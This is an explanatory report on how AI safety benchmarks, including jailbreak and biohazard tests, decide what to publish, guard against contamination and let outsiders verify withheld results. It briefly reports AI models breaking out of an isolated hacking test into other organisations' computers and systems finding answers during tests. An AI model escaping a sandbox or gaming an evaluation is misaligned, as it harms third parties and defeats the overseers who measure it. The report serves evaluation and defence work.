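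MLCommons withholds much more of its October 2026 jailbreak benchmark, including all the disguised prompts and the code that produces them. A disguised prompt may show a wrongdoer how to get a model to answer a harmful request, while an ordinary prompt shows only what to ask, which he already knows. Withholding more therefore does not mean that MLCommons now considers every test prompt too dangerous to publish.

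### Irreversible decisions and the worst realistic harm

Maple and colleagues treated each decision about publication as irreversible, because nobody can recall a published result. They judged the material by the worst harm that could realistically follow, not by the harm they expected in a typical case. For each type of harm, they considered:

- how severe and widespread it could be, and whether anyone could reverse it;
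- whether the content has a lawful purpose;
- whether wrongdoers mainly lack information or physical resources;
- how sophisticated the people likely to act on it are.

Weapons that kill indiscriminately received close scrutiny under these criteria because their worst effects are catastrophic and hard to contain, and because a lack of specialised knowledge stops many people from making them. A small amount of information could therefore do more harm here than in a field where wrongdoers mainly lack equipment. MLCommons publishes only one combined weapons result for all the models it tested, and expects never to publish anything more detailed.

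Child sexual exploitation, the only category whose content has no lawful purpose, received equal scrutiny. Experts in Europe and North America reviewed MLCommons' approach to it. MLCommons withheld the category's results for each named model in October, but expects to publish them in future releases because child-safety experts said they would be valuable to organisations that respond to such abuse.

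The different treatment makes sense if detailed results help defenders more in one field than in the other. A child-protection organisation could use them to decide which models to watch for and which developers to press for fixes. Maple and colleagues do not identify a similar group outside the AI companies that needs detailed results about weapons. A developer can also block all sexual material about children without obstructing any legitimate use, whereas blocking everything about pathogens would obstruct medical research.

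Maple and colleagues' argument is still incomplete. The tested models are open-weight, so an offender could use the results to choose one and download it. They do not estimate this risk or how much the results would help child-protection organisations.

For now, MLCommons withholds detailed results for named models on every type of harm, because its margins of error would not account for the AI judge's mistakes. The judge returns only "violation" or "no violation", with no measure of uncertainty. Also, the disguised prompts for each type of harm are versions of the same 24 requests, so hundreds of replies may provide little more evidence than 24 would. As its measurements improve, MLCommons plans to publish more detail, except about weapons.

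Judging material by its worst realistic harm is sensible when nobody can reverse the decision. But researchers could use this rule to justify withholding almost anything, since they can nearly always imagine a serious misuse. MLCommons partly avoided this by asking child-safety experts what they would gain from the results. For each part they plan to withhold, other teams could find someone who would use it and ask what for.

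### How BioDisclose sorts its replies

Zhu and colleagues divide their material more finely than MLCommons does. They sent 480 prompts, based on 24 scenarios, to five AI models and collected 2,400 replies. Their automated grader gave each reply a score from 0 to 3, and their release policy depends on that scale:

| Grade | What the reply contains | Number of replies | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A refusal or no relevant technical information | 1,411 (58.8%) | Generally public after screening |
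| 1 | General concepts | 123 (5.1%) | Generally public after screening |
| 2 | Specific materials, conditions or some of the steps | 809 (33.7%) | Public after any necessary redaction |
| 3 | A complete procedure | 57 (2.4%) | Restricted |

The policy fully restricts only 57 replies, but somebody has to read more than 800 others to decide what to remove. The automated grades cannot replace this work. When two people graded a sample of 250 replies, they found that the automated grader had missed 9% of those that contained specific details or a complete procedure. If the researchers relied on its grades alone, they could publish some dangerous replies.

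Anyone will be able to see the harm categories, grading rules, code, overall results, and versions of the scenarios and prompts with the sensitive details removed. Researchers will have to apply for the original high-risk prompts and the most serious replies. Zhu and colleagues can still publish the labels for restricted replies, so readers can recalculate the failure rates without seeing the replies.

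Zhu and colleagues are less cautious with their detailed scores. A table in the paper shows how often each named model gave specific information in each of six biomedical fields. In one field, two models never did, while another did in 45 of its 80 replies. MLCommons would withhold this kind of comparison for weapons because a wrongdoer could use it to choose which model to ask. The scores are also imprecise because each is based on only four scenarios. Zhu and colleagues give margins of error for each model's overall rate but not for the detailed scores. They carefully removed sensitive details from the prompts, yet the table could help a wrongdoer more than some of those details.

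### What the newest rankings publish

Gray Swan keeps the items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that they stay out of training data, but publishes the results for each model by name. The tracker's charts and data carry a CC BY licence. Gray Swan had published 78 model reports by early December 2026.

Some of these reports cover the subject MLCommons is most secretive about. Gray Swan ranks 54 models by how often their guardrails fail to stop attempts to get help with chemical weapons. For two models released in November, the failure rates were 1.4% and 5.7%. That difference is useful both to a company choosing between the models and to someone who wants help with a weapon. If Gray Swan has already ranked a model, MLCommons protects the public less by withholding a similar result.

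Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and compares AI models, has launched a Safety Index that combines four public evaluations with one of its own (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). Outsiders can inspect the public evaluations, but developers may have trained on them. If a model does much better on these than on the firm's own test, its developer may have gamed them, or the firm's test may be harder because it checks whether refusals hold when users try to get round them. Readers need all five scores to notice such a gap, because the combined score hides it.

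The index also rewards models for answering harmless requests, so a developer cannot get the best score by making a model refuse everything. It deliberately leaves out subjects where the right answer depends heavily on judgement or context. A benchmark of coercive control would therefore measure something the index currently does not.

The Christchurch Call Foundation tested 11 chatbots for Elevate. Before the launch, the foundation and Digital Public Square invited researchers and professionals to get in touch if they wanted the dataset and testing tools. The invitation does not state who qualifies, what users may publish or whether developers may train on the conversations, so anyone who plans to use Elevate should ask for written terms first.

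### How test items lose their value

Contamination can happen without intent to cheat, because developers train models on so much web text that it may include a public benchmark.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways in which a system can get answers that it should have worked out for itself:

1. The items are in its training data, perhaps in translated or reworded form.
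2. The items are private, but the training data includes the documents that researchers used to write them.
3. The system has learned how an event turned out, although the item asks it to predict the outcome. This matters for tests of forecasting but rarely for tests of harmful content.
4. The items are new but follow a familiar pattern. If every controlling thread has five messages and ends with a deadline, a service may learn to flag deadlines.
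5. The system finds the answers during the test, for example by searching the web.

Keeping the items private protects only against the first of these, and only partly, because the developer of a hosted system receives the items during the test. A research team can ask the developer not to keep or train on them, but usually cannot check whether it complies.

A team can limit the damage by replacing its items regularly. Maple and colleagues cite research that found most public benchmarks stop being useful almost immediately. But new items do not help much if they follow the old pattern. Angulo and colleagues describe a study in which models did well on newly written maths problems but often failed when researchers changed the names or numbers, or added an irrelevant clause.

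They recommend that researchers decide on such changes in advance and report scores, with margins of error, for both the original and altered items. The coercive-control team could change the number of messages and the order of events without changing whether the thread is controlling. A much lower score on the altered threads would suggest that the service had learned the pattern. Replacing items also makes results harder to compare over time, so the team should test the same systems on both the old and new sets at least once.

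Another defence is a marker string, a long random code that researchers put in every file of a dataset. Developers can search for the code and remove the files before training. If a model can complete the code, it has almost certainly trained on a file that contained it. BIG-bench, a large public collection of language tests, carried such a code, but OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of the collection had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data. OpenAI left BIG-bench out of GPT-4's published results.

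A marker string can't protect copies that leave it out. Someone who quotes three threads in a blog post probably won't include it, and neither will someone who translates or rewords them. Software that looks for matching text can also miss reworded copies. According to Angulo and colleagues, an earlier study trained a fairly small model on reworded test items that such software missed, and the model's scores rose to the level of GPT-4. Marker strings are easy to add and worth including, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a model has never seen the items.

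Researchers can also forbid training on their dataset. In 2024, MLCommons required organisations that published results for their models to promise that they had not trained directly on the benchmark, and to retract the results if they later found its items in their training data. MLCommons could publicly correct false claims, refuse the use of its trademarks, or permanently ban a system. These penalties matter only to companies that want to advertise an MLCommons score. The CC BY licence on the prompts did not itself prohibit training.

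Nobody appears to have measured how often developers obey such terms. Violations are hard to prove because outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most commercial models. Angulo and colleagues point out that questioning a closed model cannot rule out that it was trained on an item, so they want researchers to report contamination as "unknown" when they cannot check it.

A complete ban on training on the benchmark could also keep developers from fixing the failures it exposes. The team releasing it may want developers to train their systems on some of the items, provided they don't use the same items as proof of improvement. The licence can permit training on a practice set and forbid it on the test set.

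None of these defences stops a system from finding the answers during a test. Testers usually guard against this by disconnecting the system from the internet and removing any answers from the computer it uses. Angulo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which AI models broke out of an isolated test of their hacking skills and into other organisations' computers. Investigators disagree about whether the models reached the answers that way. The developer had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings, so the incident does not show how often this happens. A moderation service that only reads messages is much less likely to do this than an AI agent with tools, but a chatbot with web search could easily find a published benchmark.

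Angulo and colleagues had two people review 41 documents about AI evaluations, and none addressed all five forms of contamination. The reviewers' agreement was poor, with a median kappa of 0.21 for individual questions, so the review's percentages are uncertain. They disagreed mostly about when a question applied, not about what a document stated.

### What gated access can and cannot do

Gated access can serve two purposes that need different levels of control. To reduce contamination, a team mainly has to keep out web crawlers. Requiring users to register and accept terms will stop many of them, even if registration is free and open to anyone. To prevent misuse, the team has to decide whom to trust, which takes much more work and excludes more people.

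Zhu and colleagues ask applicants for restricted material to state their institutional affiliation, research purpose, intended use and plan for handling the data. Successful applicants must agree not to redistribute the material, use it to make AI systems more capable of harm, or print sensitive passages. They may receive only the part they need. These are reasonable conditions for sharing instructions that could help someone make a biological weapon.

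The same conditions would work less well for coercive control. A university laboratory can easily provide an affiliation and a data plan, but a freelance journalist, a former moderator or a small survivors' group may not be able to. These people might notice a wrong label that the laboratory would miss. A team could accept references from charities as well as universities, and offer a standard data plan that a small group can follow. Someone outside the team should also review refusals, because researchers have an interest in turning away their critics.

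Long delays can exclude people too. A student with three months to finish a project cannot wait four months for permission. A team that uses gated access should therefore promise to answer within a fixed time, such as two weeks, and arrange for someone to handle requests after the project's funding ends.

Terms of use are hard to enforce once somebody has a copy. The team can refuse further access, complain to the person's employer or go to court, but it cannot recover every copy, and it may not know who leaked the data. To trace a leak, it can give each recipient a slightly different version, for example by changing the minutes in a few timestamps. The changes must not affect a system's verdict. Ten details with two possible values each are enough to distinguish 1,024 copies (2¹⁰), but two recipients who compared their copies could find the differences and remove them.

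These access restrictions deter people who have a job or reputation to lose. They offer little protection against someone who applies under a false name, so a team should not rely on them to share material that would be catastrophic if it leaked.

### What the coercive-control team releases

The team tests moderation services, so it has no AI judge whose settings it could publish. It has added 400 harmless threads to its 400 controlling ones and split each group in half for the retest.

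| Part | Who can have it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of coercive control and list of tactics | Everyone | Websites can check whether their own rules cover them |
| Labelling guidelines, counting rule and labellers' votes | Everyone | Readers can identify disputed labels |
| Code that runs the test and calculates the rates | Everyone | Others can find errors, and the code contains no threads |
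| First half of the threads | Anyone who registers and accepts the terms | Developers can use them for repairs, while registration keeps out many web crawlers |
| Second half of the threads | Nobody except the services during testing, until after the retest | The team needs unpublished items to check a repair |
| More explicit versions of some threads | Only the trained people who wrote them | Readers need only the counts |
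| Each service's verdict on each thread | That service's developer, and researchers who sign an agreement | With the threads, the verdicts list messages that each service lets through |
| Miss and false alarm rates for each named service | Everyone, with margins of error | Customers can choose a better service |
| Miss rates for each tactic | Everyone for all services combined, and each developer for its own | Developers can plan repairs without showing abusers which service misses a particular tactic |

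Rates for each tactic would also be imprecise for named services. If the controlling threads are split equally among eight tactics, each rate comes from 50 threads. For a service that misses half of them, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points in either direction, so many apparent differences between services could be due to chance.

Every file carries a marker string. The terms allow developers to train on the first half if they disclose it when they publish a score, but forbid training on the second half. After the retest, the hosted services will have received the second half twice. The team then releases the second half under the same terms as the first and writes a new private set.

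## How can others check a result when some of the data is withheld?

Outsiders can check much of a result if the researchers keep a complete record and let someone independent examine it. The coercive-control team keeps half of its message threads private until the retest. Other researchers can't repeat that part of the test exactly before then, but they can write similar threads, and an auditor can inspect the originals.

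### Rerunning, replicating and auditing

Rerunning a test means sending the original items to the same system and scoring the answers in the same way. The ACM, a professional body for computing, calls a result "reproducible" if an independent group obtains it with the original researchers' materials. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition. A rerun can reveal a software bug or a lucky result. It requires the items, code, settings and judge, and access to the same version of the system. If the items are private, only people the team trusts with them can rerun the test.

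The ACM calls a result "replicable" if an independent group obtains it with materials of its own. For a benchmark, the group would write new threads from the published definitions and labelling guidelines, which it can do even if the original threads stay private. This is also the best test of whether a blind spot is real, because a quirk of the original threads would not carry over to new ones. If a service catches most of the new threads, the original team can run both sets on the same day to check whether the new ones are easier.

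An auditor recounts the failures from the saved items, answers and verdicts, and checks some of the labels, without testing the system again. This works even after a developer has withdrawn the product, if someone kept these records. The audit cannot show whether the system would fail in the same way on other threads.

Rerunning the same items makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose a service originally missed 120 of 200 controlling threads (60%), and an outsider later counts 102 misses (51%). If she used 200 new threads, the 9-point drop is within the margin of error of about 10 points. If she used the original threads, she can compare the verdicts one by one, and might find that the service now catches 24 threads it used to miss and misses 6 it used to catch. Random variation would produce such an uneven split less than once in 500 reruns, so the service has probably changed.

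### Why even an open benchmark may not reproduce

Publishing all the data doesn't guarantee that others will get the same result. Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat 18 software engineering studies that had used OpenAI models and published their materials. Only five were complete enough to run. None of the five fully reproduced, though two seemed partly reproducible. Five studies are too few to give a reliable rate, and safety tests may differ. The other 13 attempts failed because the materials were incomplete or would not run, which better records would have prevented even if the models kept changing.

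Developers can change a hosted system without changing its name. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) lists the model's parameters, default instructions, safety filters and the software that runs it among the parts that may change. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) attributes a large overnight shift in one model's accuracy to a change OpenAI made on 20 November 2024. Some developers offer fixed versions for this reason. OpenAI promises not to alter its fixed versions in ways that affect their answers, but Angermeir and colleagues point out that nobody has shown how well it keeps this promise.

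Answers also vary between runs of an unchanged model, partly because models usually choose their words with some randomness, and partly because computers process requests in batches whose size can affect how numbers are rounded. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that at higher randomness settings, nearly every run gave a unique answer. The study compared wording rather than meaning, so it does not show how often a refusal would become a failure. Rare failures are easy to miss. A chatbot that fails on a prompt 20% of the time will pass five runs in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

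A new AI judge can change the scores even if every answer stays the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. One new version was clearly more lenient than its predecessor, although users often expect a newer judge to be stricter. Another, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top selection changed. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so someone reading only the explanations might have missed the problem.

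The same version of Mistral could still tell good from bad in code reviews, so these results do not predict how a new judge would score harmful replies, and researchers have to check that on their own material. Zhang and Yang suggest collecting about 200 scores on items of known quality before relying on a new judge. Updating may not be worth the trouble. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of one commercial judge and found no reliable improvement.

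*OpenSafeIntent* publishes its prompts and code but scores replies with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which runs on a hosted service. If Anthropic withdraws that version, nobody will be able to repeat the scoring exactly. Researchers who have saved the original replies can still score them with a new judge model. If the scores change by more than they did between two runs of the old judge, the difference comes from the new judge, not the system under test.

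### The minimum record

A team should keep the following record for every test, including the parts it does not publish:

| What to record | Why others need it |
|---|---|
| Each system's exact version, the test dates, and whether the team used the app or the programming interface | The developer may change the product without renaming it |
| Settings, including instructions, randomness, answer format and web access | A different setting can produce a different failure rate |
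| Number of runs per item, and every request that failed | One lucky pass can hide a frequent failure |
| Scoring rules, with the judge's version, prompt and threshold | Others can apply the same standard |
| Raw judgments: every label and verdict, from before anyone settled disagreements | Others can recount the failures under a different rule |
| Margins of error and what they cover | Others can tell whether a new result really differs |
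| Description of the dataset: sources, languages, gaps, sensitive content and intended uses | Users can see which conclusions the items support |
| Version history and a contact for corrections | Users can report mistakes and know which items produced a score |

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differs between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, so answer format matters when checking a result. The judge model's prompt matters as much as its version. For example, *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates a hidden policy change by giving the same judge model a stricter scoring prompt.

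Failed requests are especially important in a safety benchmark. In *Who Drifted*, a content filter stopped the judge from scoring three of about 1,500 ordinary replies. A filter could block far more replies about violence or abuse, probably including the worst ones. If researchers left those out without saying so, the tested model's failure rate would look too low.

Suppose the coercive-control team learns after release that ten threads have the wrong label. If it quietly corrects the file, two researchers could test the same service with what they think is the same benchmark and get different results. The team should release the corrected file as version 1.1, list the ten changes, keep version 1.0 available and recalculate its published rates.

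### What the main conferences require

The most detailed rules come from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference with a separate track for evaluations and datasets. Authors must give reviewers access to the data at submission, without reviewers having to ask them for it. They must also submit working code if their main contribution is a reusable tool such as a benchmark suite. If the paper is accepted, they must make the data and code public by the deadline for the final version.

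Authors also submit a description of the dataset in Croissant, a format that software can read. The NeurIPS hosting guidelines require it to cover limitations, biases, sensitive information, intended uses, social impact (including misuse) and how the authors collected and labelled the data. In a blog post, the track's chairs warned that reviewers would see a flag on any dataset without this information (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*). An earlier version of the guidelines also listed a maintenance plan, but the current minimum does not include one.

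The track's guidance (NeurIPS, 2026) allows authors to restrict data in two cases. They may keep some test items private to avoid contamination, but the public part must be the paper's main contribution. They may gate access only if this is necessary for the public good, for example because the data contain sensitive medical information. The application process must be open to a large section of the public, give access quickly and last for many years. Authors who gate access for other reasons risk rejection without review.

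The coercive-control team could therefore keep half its threads private. It requires registration for the other half, partly to keep out web crawlers, and NeurIPS might not accept that as a public-interest reason. The team would have to show that registration protects people from abuse, or release those threads openly. A team can also release data too openly. The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines give a child-safety dataset without appropriate gated access as an example of a paper that may need an ethics review.

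Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, authors whose paper exposes a security vulnerability should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. Many owners have no such procedure for a blind spot.

Other conferences require less. ICLR encourages authors to submit code for its 2027 meeting but does not require reviewers to look at the code, and only recommends an ethics statement. In 2026, ICLR made its reproducibility statement optional. ICML told authors not to link to public code repositories in their 2026 submissions, because a link could reveal who they were. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main language-technology conferences, requires a checklist on data, methods and risks. Since 2025, it has published the answers for accepted papers, and it can reject a paper for misleading answers (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*).

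### How authors answer the safeguards question

On the NeurIPS checklist, authors state whether their paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. They answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" and add a sentence or two of explanation. Authors can answer "yes" for very different precautions. Answering "no" is generally not a reason for rejection.

Reviewers can check some of these precautions in the released files. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of safety and privacy advice, reports that its researchers excluded unsafe questions by hand and reworded the rest so readers could not trace them to the original Reddit posts. A reviewer can read the questions and search for the original posts. *ThinkSafe* (2026) promises to release only refusals and harmless reasoning, and a reviewer can look through a sample for anything else.

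A promise about future access is harder to check. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) relies on a gated release plan, separate licences for different parts of the data, and an outside review of the content. Reviewers can read the plan and licences but cannot know whether the researchers will turn away unsuitable applicants.

Some precautions do little to prevent misuse. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of moral judgments about images, cites content warnings and an audit of its generated pictures as safeguards. The warnings protect viewers, and the audit looked for visual faults such as distorted bodies. *AuditRepairBench* (2026) lists controlled access to its full records, which can limit misuse, and cryptographic hashes, which only help show that files have not changed.

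*Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) answers "N/A", which should mean that a paper poses no such risk, but then describes its safety and privacy filters. Readers cannot tell whether the researchers saw no risk or believed that the filters had removed it. These six papers show that a reviewer has to read the explanation, though they don't show how common each kind of answer is.

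NeurIPS gives reviewers an automated report on each dataset. The report shows whether links work and whether authors have filled in the required fields, but not whether their descriptions are true.

### Letting outsiders examine private evidence

Maple and colleagues recommend keeping test settings, timestamps, outputs and scoring records in a secure store for authorised auditors. MLCommons has kept the prompts, responses, human labels and scores for every model in its jailbreak benchmark. An auditor with access to these records could recalculate a grade or settle a developer's complaint about a verdict.

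A conference can instead ask a few reviewers to read a confidential appendix. This takes less work, but volunteers with several other papers to review are unlikely to check hundreds of labels. For very dangerous material, auditors could send their analysis code to the secure store and receive only the totals. This would prevent them from leaking the items, but also from judging the labels themselves.

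An independent laboratory can also rerun the private items through its own account with the system's developer. This guards against mistakes in the original team's software if the laboratory writes its own code. Each rerun also puts another copy of the items on the developer's servers, so the team should not repeat it often.

Sometimes researchers can rebuild withheld data from public sources. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) releases its prompts only to researchers who apply for them, but anyone can reconstruct a related comparison set of 388 prompts by matching the published labels to an older public dataset. This makes the results easier to check, but restricting access to those 388 prompts stops almost nobody from getting them.

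### How a hash proves that items have not changed

A sceptic might suspect the coercive-control team of replacing some private threads after seeing which ones the services missed. The team can rule this out with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns any file into 64 characters. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. The method is designed so that nobody can feasibly recover a file from its hash or make a different file with the same hash.

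The team would use it as follows:

1. Before the first test, it saves the 400 private threads and their labels in one file. It adds a long random code, so that nobody can guess the contents and confirm the guess by hashing it.
2. It calculates the file's hash.
3. It publishes the hash on a site that records the date and that the team cannot edit, such as a public research registry.
4. After the retest, it releases the file with the random code. Anyone can calculate the hash again and compare it with the published one.

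If the hashes match, the team has not altered the file since it published the hash. A mismatch means the file has changed, but the change could be as trivial as an extra space, so the team should keep an exact copy and never open it in a program that might reformat it.

A team that never intends to release its items can hash each one separately, with its own random code. An auditor then chooses 30 of the 400 threads at random and asks to see them. If the team had altered 40 threads, the auditor would find at least one of them about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96).

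A hash doesn't prove that the threads are realistic, that the labels are right, that the team sent those threads to the services or that nobody leaked them. A dishonest team could prepare five sets, publish five hashes and later reveal only the set with the most dramatic result. To prevent this, a team should register a single hash with a description of the planned test. It should also hash the raw verdicts as soon as testing ends, before it tells any developer the results.

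Zhang and Yang used a similar procedure in their study of judges. At each of six stages, they fixed the prompts, the analysis scripts and the hashes of their code before the judges produced any scores. They logged 17 later amendments and released the records of 14,882 requests to the judges, so readers can compare what they planned with what they did.

### Does the public have to trust insiders?

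When evidence is restricted, most readers have to trust someone who has seen it. When Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford launched a public comparison of 24 language models in 2024, they wrote in *HELM Safety* that outside evaluations were often opaque. The UK's AI Safety Institute, for example, had reported results for five models without naming them. Other organisations had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but the wider research community could not corroborate their findings.

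The Stanford team responded by running five existing benchmarks on every model and publishing the results. This let readers compare named models on the same tests, but developers can train on the test items because they are public. AI models also scored the answers in four of the five benchmarks, so the results could change if a different model did the scoring.

Some evaluators have become more open since then. MLCommons and Gray Swan name the models they grade, although the GAO still used letters instead of model names in its detailed results. NeurIPS now lists rigorous reruns and audits of earlier evaluations among the work it accepts, which gives researchers more reason to do them.

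Independent access has improved less. Maple and colleagues argue that verification should not rest on a developer's word alone, and they offer controlled access to auditors and researchers. The only completed review they mention covered the attack software and was done by a member organisation of MLCommons. That review may have caught programming mistakes, but it does not answer the Stanford criticism, because the reviewer was not an outsider.

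The coercive-control team can do better by letting the developers jointly nominate one expert auditor and a survivors' organisation nominate another. A university that took no part in the study pays both. The auditors can inspect every thread, label and verdict. They publish their report without needing the team's approval and list anything the team refused to show them.
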